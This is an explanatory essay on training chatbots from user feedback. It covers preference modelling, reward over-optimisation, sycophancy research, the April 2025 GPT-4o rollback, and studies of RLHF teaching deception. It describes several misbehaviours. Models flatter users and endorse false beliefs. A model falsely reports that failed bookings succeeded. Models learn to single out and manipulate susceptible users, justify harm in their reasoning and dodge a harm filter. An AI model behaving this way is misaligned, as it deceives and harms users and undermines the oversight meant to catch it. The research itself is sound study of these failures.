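Suppose the model drafts the boiler email with the wrong date. The user asks for something shorter, and the model shortens the email well but keeps the wrong date. The user then writes, "The date's wrong." The short draft is logged as bad because of a mistake that the long draft introduced, while the complaint about the long draft concerns only its length. Training on these labels makes the successful shortening less probable, and the labels don't link the date error to the draft that introduced it.

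Long conversations offer the most opportunities to attribute a complaint to the wrong response, and they also contain the most frequent feedback. Of the 86 WildChat messages that Liu and colleagues labelled at the fifth turn or later, 85 contained feedback. By then a complaint could concern any of at least four responses. When an agent carries out many steps, the gap between an error and the complaint about it can be even longer. If a coding assistant chooses the wrong database on Monday and the user discovers the problem on Thursday, the complaint appears after the assistant's latest action, even if that action had nothing to do with the database.

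## Does a user's choice show what the user wants?

Even if every user reacted to every response and every complaint were matched to the right response, a developer's log would record only what people did, and people often do things they would rather not have done. A guest at a party can eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping the host will take the bowl away, and a host who goes by what the guest eats will refill it.

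Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to question revealed preference, economists' assumption that people's choices show what they want. They write about feeds of posts and videos, but a developer who rewards a chatbot for long conversations or return visits makes the same assumption. In the paper's model, the platform wants only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading users and not from chasing advertising revenue.

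### A model with two selves

The model divides a person into a reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, and an impulsive self, which can keep the person there. The person sees one item after another. With probability $p$ an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the person moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave.

While the reflective self is interested, each item gives it an average value of $v$. After each item, its interest continues with probability $q$. With every item, the person also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

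A visit therefore has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v - W$ from each. The impulsive self then carries on for another $p/(1-p)$ items, each of which costs $W$ and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts gives

$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the expected value is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

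Suppose $v$ = 2, $W$ = 1 and $q$ = 0.8, so the person wants five items on average. The table shows what happens as the content appeals more to impulse.

| Chance that an item appeals to impulse ($p$) | Unwanted items | Length of visit | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because the person stays away | 0 | 0 |

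The visit becomes twice as long, but its value to the user falls to zero. With slightly more temptation, the user quits altogether, which looks to the developer like a devoted user leaving without warning.

The developer could also have reached an average visit of eight items by making the content interesting for longer. With $q$ = 0.875 and no appeal to impulse, the person wants eight items and gets a value of 8 from them, compared with 2 in the table. The average visit in the log is eight items in both cases.

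Longer use can be worse even for someone with no impulsive self. If $q$ is 0.9 but each item is worth only 1.2, the person stays for ten items and gains 2, less than the 5 they would have gained from five better items. An assistant that takes ten messages to finish a five-message job would produce this pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the content that maximises use is not the content that maximises value, it must either appeal more to impulse or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less each time. They also prove that if no content appeals much to impulse and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising use comes close to maximising value.

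### Twitter's ranking and its users' stated wishes

The model shows how what people use could differ from what they value, but only evidence about real people can show whether it does. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm chose for people with what those people said they wanted. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting behaviour such as replying, retweeting or lingering. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets it would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

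Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Yet the participants rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones, a very small difference, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked feed contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and its political tweets left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

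Engagement still has some value as a guide, since the overall difference favours the algorithm. But the results show that it can conflict with users' stated wishes about one kind of content while roughly matching them on the rest, and a developer who checks only the average would miss this. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole, and judging about twenty tweets in a row may have tired them.

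### Approval of an affirming answer

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel may want to hear that they were right, even if hearing that they were wrong would serve them better. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this kind of sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's actions regardless of their merit. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Eleven AI models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

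The Decoder describes one of the cases, in which someone left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply on Reddit said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The 51% is weaker evidence of flattery than it appears. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers made each model choose between two labels, meaning "in the wrong" and "not in the wrong". A model that picked labels at random would have sided with the writer half the time. To tell flattery from poor judgement, one would also need to know how often the models condemned people the community had cleared.

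Better evidence comes from about 3,000 general requests for advice, which the models answered in their own words. Human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. Those rates count only answers that took an explicit position, and a typical model took one in fewer than a third of its answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

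Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how affirmation affects the people who receive it. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. Those who talked to the affirming version rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and said they were more likely to use it again.

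In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit had judged the writer to be wrong, and the effects on their judgement were larger. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, half of those who had received affirming advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received critical advice.

The participants preferred the affirming model to one that condemned them, but they may not have preferred it to a balanced one. The researchers included no neutral version because they found that people often took neutral answers as approval. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The participants also gave their ratings straight afterwards. The experiments show that people approve of answers that outsiders have reason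 to think are bad for them. But nobody went back to ask the participants for their considered preferences, meaning what they would endorse on reflection or in hindsight.

Real users' ratings show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) compares thumbs ratings for ordinary conversations with those for conversations the researchers flagged as potentially disempowering, for example because they might distort a user's values or actions. Users who rated the flagged conversations gave a thumbs-up more often than usual. Ratings were lower when a conversation contained markers that the user's value judgements or actions had been distorted, which often included signs of regret. People may rate a conversation differently once they have seen its results. But if regret helped the researchers identify those conversations, the low ratings are less surprising. If developers use such ratings as a reward,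 training may also make the model more agreeable.

### Ratings given after the consequences are known

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how much people's ratings change when they learn the outcome. In their simulated shop, a buyer might need a television with 8K resolution and have three to choose from, but only the chatbot can see which of them have it. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable set cost $800 would score 0.8.

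They used DPO to train two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the buyer and supplied the preferences. For one version, it judged the service immediately after the conversation, and for the other, it first found out whether the product met the buyer's requirement. Immediate judgements encouraged false claims. For example, a Llama 2 model trained on them told a buyer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

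The researchers then had 200 people shop using answers from one version or the other. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Version trained on immediate judgements | Version trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
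| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer with only the first ratings would think the two versions were equally good. Among people who used the first version, those ratings had no significant correlation with how good the purchase was. The second version did much better, although its training used only simulated buyers and outcomes.

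Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to mislead. A false claim about a television raises the buyer's expectations, and therefore the immediate rating, but it doesn't change the simulated television's resolution. The chatbot may learn something false about televisions from errors in the simulation, but those errors don't reward it for making claims it has evidence against.

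Hindsight is unusually easy in the shop because the researchers gave each participant a requirement, and one fact was enough to tell whether the purchase met it. Someone who follows advice to stop speaking to their sister may not know for years whether the advice was good, and will never see what would have happened otherwise. The researchers acknowledge that consequences that unfold over many stages would need a more elaborate simulation.

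### When the system changes what people want

Relying on hindsight also means assuming that the person looking back wants the same things as the person who asked. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well, so it does that. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content about it. If a developer asked her then, she would approve of what the assistant had done, although the earlier Alice would have been horrified.

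Carroll and colleagues describe such cases by letting the reward function itself change. They write $\theta_t$ for everything about a person at time $t$ that affects their judgements, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action $a_t$ in the same situation $s_t$ can then have a different reward depending on which version of the person judges it. Two natural ways of adding up those rewards are

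$$\text{judged as it happens} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t) \qquad\qquad \text{judged from the start} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t)$$

In another of their examples, a system has ten chances to show a conspiracy theory to a man called Bob. At first, he would rate seeing one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. Showing him nothing is worth 0.

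| Whose preferences count | Total for showing ten conspiracy theories | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | Show none |
| Bob's at each moment | +800 | Show all ten |
| Bob's at the end | +1,000 | Show all ten |

Using Bob's original preferences fails when those preferences are bad to begin with. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories, the system would have to keep showing them to him forever, even though he would lose interest if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. A therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences at the first session and never updates them could likewise encourage unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

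Later preferences shouldn't always take priority either. In an example the researchers adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. If the assistant defers to that later view, it leaves his greatest ambition unfulfilled.

The figures in the table don't determine which version of a person should count. If the example used classical music, which Bob dislikes until he has heard some, instead of conspiracy theories, every figure could stay the same. Many people would then think the system had done Bob a favour. Choosing a moment from which to judge therefore means deciding which changes in a person are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing. Every one either rewarded some influence that people wouldn't want or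 was so cautious that in many situations it prevented the system from acting at all. The researchers still hope that assistants can do acceptably without a perfect rule, because people manage to help each other without one.

Interaction data usually records how people judge a response at the time, as in the middle row of Bob's table. How much training on this data rewards a system for changing people depends on how far into the future rewards are counted. Showing Bob his first conspiracy theory loses 100 points, so the system benefits from showing it only if later rewards also count. By the same reasoning, rewarding a chatbot for return visits creates a stronger incentive to change its users than rewarding it for their reaction to one response. Carroll and colleagues warn that counting rewards over a shorter period is only a partial remedy, because it can create incentives for other kinds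 of influence. Their examples show what these objectives would reward but don't measure whether any deployed chatbot has changed its users in this way.

### The case for trusting choices

A developer who gives choices less weight has to rely more on something else, and what people say they want is not obviously a better guide. Choices can reflect knowledge that users never put into words, such as how a particular landlord responds to friendly emails. Users also give up time and attention when they choose, but give up nothing by telling a survey that they want more serious journalism. People may describe the habits they wish they had or, like the people in Converse's political surveys, give an answer when they have no opinion. An algorithm that ranked tweets by predicted behaviour did slightly better than a feed of the most recent tweets, even when judged by what Twitter users said they wanted.

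Stated wishes are not always more admirable, either. Milli and colleagues ranked the twenty or so tweets each participant had judged by what the participant said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the participant's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the participant's own side and about as much towards the other. With more tweets to choose from, the feed might have included more civil ones from opponents. Still, the result suggests that people's preference for their own political side is partly deliberate, not just an impulse that the algorithm exploits.

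Another objection is that a developer that overrides people's choices is being paternalistic. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences. Someone who planned to practise Italian with a chatbot but spent the evening talking about football may have wasted the evening, or may have enjoyed it more than they expected. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't determine which choices are mistakes. A developer that trains the chatbot to steer people back to Italian is applying its own idea of a good evening, perhaps to millions of people.

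However, a developer who follows people's choices still has to make such judgements, because the choices conflict. Twitter's users chose which accounts to follow and which tweets to linger on, and the two feeds in the audit gave priority to different choices. Alice chose to have her assistant refuse unhealthy food, and later chose to order some. The developer has to decide which of these choices to count, even if the decision is to count only clicks.

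The objection is weakest when people change their verdict after learning a relevant fact, as many buyers did when they found that their television lacked the feature they needed. A developer who trains on the second verdict is still following the user's judgement. The objection is much stronger for the live conversations about personal conflicts, where the participants never withdrew their approval and may have been right. A developer who trained a model to urge everyone to apologise would be deciding users' quarrels for them. But Cheng and colleagues also found that the affirming answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A model could mention it and still let the user decide whether to apologise.

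## What does a model learn when it is optimised against imperfect feedback?

Even after a developer decides which of a user's choices should count, the reward used in training is only an estimate of them, and any estimate is wrong about some responses. Training makes high-scoring responses more probable, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward is mistaken. As training continues, more of the model's responses can be ones that the reward scores too highly, and a reward that was accurate enough at the start then becomes a worse guide.

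### How quality rises and then falls

Researchers had often noticed this over-optimisation, but measuring it with people would take many judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised a policy against each one. Because the gold model could score any response, they could compare its scores with those of the smaller models throughout training.

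Quality rose at first, levelled off and then fell, while the score used in training kept climbing. Two short formulas fitted the curves, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy:

$$\text{gain}_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{gain}_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The number $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how much the reward's mistakes reduce that improvement as optimisation continues. Suppose $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.25 for best-of-N selection. The gain in quality then peaks at 1 when the developer picks the best of about 150 responses. Picking the best of 60,000 would reduce the gain to 0.66, even though the selected responses would have higher scores. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then checked that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

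Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and random noise, which both follow bell curves with the same spread. A response that scores two points above average is then expected to be only one point better than average. Half of any rise in the score is noise, but quality should still keep improving, only more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise doesn't fit these assumptions or the reward has other faults that training exploits. A bias towards long answers would be one such fault.

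Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Developers add a KL penalty partly to limit over-optimisation, but it worked like stopping the training early. At any given distance from the base policy, quality was no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

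The same rise and fall appears in methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well, though a simple quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the base policy, but it didn't eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

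More feedback does help, but very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, compare preference training to picking the best item from a large random sample after comparing only some of the items. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain over the base policy has a limit:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

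Here $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that could serve as an answer to a given prompt. The first term limits how selective the policy can be, and the second limits how much can be learned from the feedback about which responses are best. With $p$ = 1, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the second limit by only 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Letting the policy move further than the feedback supports risks over-optimisation. A large volume of interaction data is therefore a smaller advantage than it looks, even before accounting for its biases.

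In experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, the best achievable gain grew roughly as this formula predicts. For the smallest reward model that Aouad and colleagues trained, a plain logarithm of $M$ fitted about as well as its square root. They selected among existing responses and did not train a policy. Neither they nor Gao and colleagues used human raters, so we know more about the shape of these curves than about the point at which a real assistant would start to get worse.

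### Do raters favour agreement?

Those curves measure how much quality is lost, but not what the model learns to do instead. That depends on which kinds of response the reward wrongly favours. The most studied error is favouring responses that agree with the user.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Its influence was still modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

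The researchers also wrote messages in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2, trained on human and AI judgements, scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the persuasive response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower almost half the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging responses to someone else's misconceptions, so flattery can't explain their mistakes, and some of them found the wrong answer more convincing.

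*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a much larger analysis from Meta, suggests that the preference for agreement is weak and partly justified, since a model ought to agree when the user is right. An AI grader judged the user's claim and how far each response endorsed it, in three datasets of human choices. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

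| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Wrong claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In many cases the gap was largest where the user's claim was valid. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a reward model trained on such data could still learn to favour agreement in general, including with users who are wrong. The largest figure in the table comes from the collection in which real users judged answers to their own messages, which should worry anyone who trains on interaction data.

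### When training amplifies agreement

A slight preference among raters could fade during training or grow into a habit. Shapira and colleagues worked out which happens when a user has signalled a false belief. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of $A$ is how often a policy agrees. The KL-penalised solution multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and divides by the total, $Z$. The trained policy's rate of agreement is therefore

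$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[A\, e^{r/\lambda}\big]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\big]$$

Subtracting the base policy's rate gives the theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\; e^{r/\lambda}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive, and training increases agreement, exactly when the agreeing responses have a larger average weight, $e^{r/\lambda}$, than the correcting ones.

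Suppose a user writes, "I'm fairly sure antibiotics will clear up my cold." The base policy agrees 20% of the time and otherwise explains why antibiotics don't work on viruses. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response, its reward is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At λ = 1, the agreeing response has weight 1.5 and the other has weight 1, so $Z$ is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.08. Dividing it by $Z$ gives about 0.07, so the probability of agreeing rises from 20% to 27%.

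The table repeats the calculation for stronger training, and for a base policy that almost never agrees.

| λ | Agreement after training, from 20% | Agreement after training, from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.15% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.22% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 5.5% |

Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the base policy's rate of agreement. If the base policy is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, $p$ is near zero and the policy hardly changes. The last row shows that this protection weakens under strong optimisation. At λ = 0.1, a common setting, an answer that the base policy gives in one in a thousand conversations appears in about one in eighteen after optimisation.

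When λ is large, so that training is weak, the theorem becomes simpler. The weight $e^{r/\lambda}$ is then close to $1 + r/\lambda$, and the change is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\lambda}\,\big(\text{average reward of agreeing responses} - \text{average reward of correcting ones}\big)$$

For the antibiotics example at λ = 1, this gives 0.16 × 0.41, or 0.065, close to the exact value of 0.073. A developer can therefore predict which way a small amount of training will shift the model by scoring some responses of each kind and comparing the averages.

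Strong training can reverse that direction because it favours the highest rewards. Suppose half of the base policy's responses agree with the user. One in ten of those is a charming answer with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The other half are corrections, each with a reward of 0.3. Corrections have the higher average reward, so light training (λ = 1) lowers agreement from 50% to 46%. With stronger training (λ = 0.1), the charming answers dominate and agreement rises to 99%. A developer who tested the policy only after light training would wrongly conclude that stronger training also lowers agreement.

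### From the raters' bias to the reward

Whether agreeing responses have a higher average reward depends on the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can show a preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues calculate the log odds that raters choose the agreeing response in each such pair, then average them over the pairs the base policy would produce. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, the reward favours agreement on average exactly when this number is positive. If the model fits less well, a positive number guarantees this only if it exceeds a threshold that depends on the error of the fit.

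Because the average uses log odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters compare each of ten agreeing responses with the same correction. They prefer each of the first nine to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth recommends taking a relative's leftover antibiotics, and they reject it 99% of the time. The average is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or −0.09, so weak training reduces agreement even though raters usually prefer most of the agreeing responses to the correction.

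A bias of this kind doesn't have to favour one side of a debate. Raters might choose the response that agrees with a nervous flyer or a climate sceptic, and also choose the one that agrees with someone who holds the opposite opinion. A dataset with equal numbers of people from both sides would still teach the policy to agree with whoever is asking.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a misconception will prefer the answer that shares it. Users who press a thumbs button are always judging answers to their own prompts. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture, but the three collections differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet tested it by having prompt writers and independent raters judge the same responses.

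Researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and either added a user's wrong guess or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The responses that endorsed the error had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The reward models therefore favoured the truth on most prompts, but training on the others would encourage a policy to endorse users' errors.

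Best-of-N selection then changed behaviour as the theory predicts. Picking from more responses made agreement more common on prompts where agreement scored higher, and correction more common on the others. This is partly built into the test, since reward scores determine both how prompts are grouped and which response is selected. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than before reinforcement learning, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of other changes.

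The theory helps explain why some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased when Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against Claude 2's reward model. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly praised arguments that users said they liked and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N selection from a different starting model made the repeated mistakes less common. Mixed results are to be expected if the reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others, and the effect depends on what the base policy already does. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't be its only source.

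### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $c$ from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief. They look for the smallest change to the trained policy that keeps it from agreeing more often than the base policy did, and prove that there is exactly one solution:

$$c = \max\left\{0,\; \lambda \log \frac{\text{average } e^{r/\lambda} \text{ of agreeing responses}}{\text{average } e^{r/\lambda} \text{ of correcting responses}}\right\}$$

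In the antibiotics example, the penalty is 0.41 at every λ. This penalty cancels the raters' preference and leaves agreement at 20%. If the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual.

The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what the base policy started with. It also requires a detector for agreement and a way of knowing which beliefs are false. Users often imply an opinion without stating it, and a response can endorse one by leaving things out. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, which is again over-optimisation, but of a different score. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers suggest a single penalty for all prompts, which would hold agreement steady only on average.

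Papadatos and Freedman found that subtracting an agreement score as a penalty made best-of-N selection less sycophantic. It is still unknown whether the smallest possible penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

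The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was the reward based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment", published on 2 May, was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift.

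A useful signal could push training towards flattery if it is given too much weight. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.5 higher than a flattering answer, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 1 higher. If the main reward has 90% of the weight and the thumbs reward has the rest, the correction leads by 0.35. If the scores stay the same but the main reward's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and training starts to favour it.

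OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. The model did well on the company's collections of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concern was about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

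The users' verdict was a less independent check than it seemed, because the A/B tests relied partly on thumbs ratings, which had also helped to train the model. If users approve of flattery, a test of their approval will count flattery as an improvement. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, people who received affirming advice also rated it more highly. Only the testers used a different standard, judging the model by the company's written principles as well as by taste.

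OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It had also realised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus.

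The episode is the best-known case of preference training going wrong in a widely used product, but it is weak evidence about the thumbs reward in particular. OpenAI's account came a week after the release, gives no measurements, and describes several changes made at the same time. OpenAI would have had to train versions with and without each change to learn how much the ratings contributed, and it doesn't report doing so.

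### Convincing people without being right

When raters can't check an answer, a model can win their approval by making a wrong answer convincing as well as by flattering them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines whether standard RLHF teaches models to do this. Earlier demonstrations had instructed models to deceive people or had used rewards designed to be exploited. In this study, people evaluated answers whose correctness the researchers knew, and the researchers compared how accurate those evaluations were before and after the models were trained. The trained models became more convincing without becoming more correct, and misled people into wrong verdicts on factual and coding questions.

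This experiment used human judges, unlike the experiments with gold reward models. It matters for every result in which raters prefer a newly trained model, because approval could rise from better answers, more persuasive wrong answers, or both.

An advantage of paid raters is that the policy usually has no information about the person who will rate its response, so training can only reward what works on raters in general. Users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a policy can adapt to them. Language models played the users, because repeatedly training on real people's reactions would have been costly and, in some situations, unethical. The simulated users talked through personal problems, asked for help with bookings, sought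 advice on risky decisions or discussed politics. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with KTO on the users' positive and negative ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

Within a few rounds, a model that had started out behaving almost entirely well was telling users what they would reward. In the booking conversations, the booking software failed, but users couldn't see that. They tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned an error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. Lang and colleagues had predicted this kind of behaviour when raters see only part of what happened.

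For conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only some users susceptible, meaning that they would reward an answer that encouraged a harmful wish. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves and to manipulate them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A small minority is enough because, in the KL-penalised solution, the best policy is calculated separately for each prompt. If the prompt contains clues about the user, the 98% who reward good advice don't change the best answer for the other 2%. They only make examples of the 2% rarer in the training data.

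Most users would never see such behaviour, and most tests would not detect it. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were susceptible, the difference in scores disappeared. Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either, because when the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful answer as good for the user.

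Two safeguards had limited success. Mixing standard safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. It also improved the benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims of success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, which the filter was less likely to recognise as harmful.

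These results depend on how the simulated users behaved, and the researchers concede that some of that behaviour was unrealistic. In the advice conversations, for instance, users who took a harmful risk always had a good experience. The results still show that a common training method can lead a model to find users who reward manipulation, if they exist, and similar behaviour emerged in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. We can't tell from them how many real users would reward manipulation or how often any deployed assistant manipulates its users.

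### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-4o to Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on about 3,300 messages written to invite agreement with a doubtful claim. The rate at which each model endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that called for correction ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, the models did so 34% of the time with users who sounded closed to disagreement, compared with 14% with users who sounded open to it.

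Every model showed more inappropriate agreement when a paragraph describing the user came directly before the message. The average increase was seven percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. OpenAI had reported that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. This experiment supports a broader effect for explicit profiles. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

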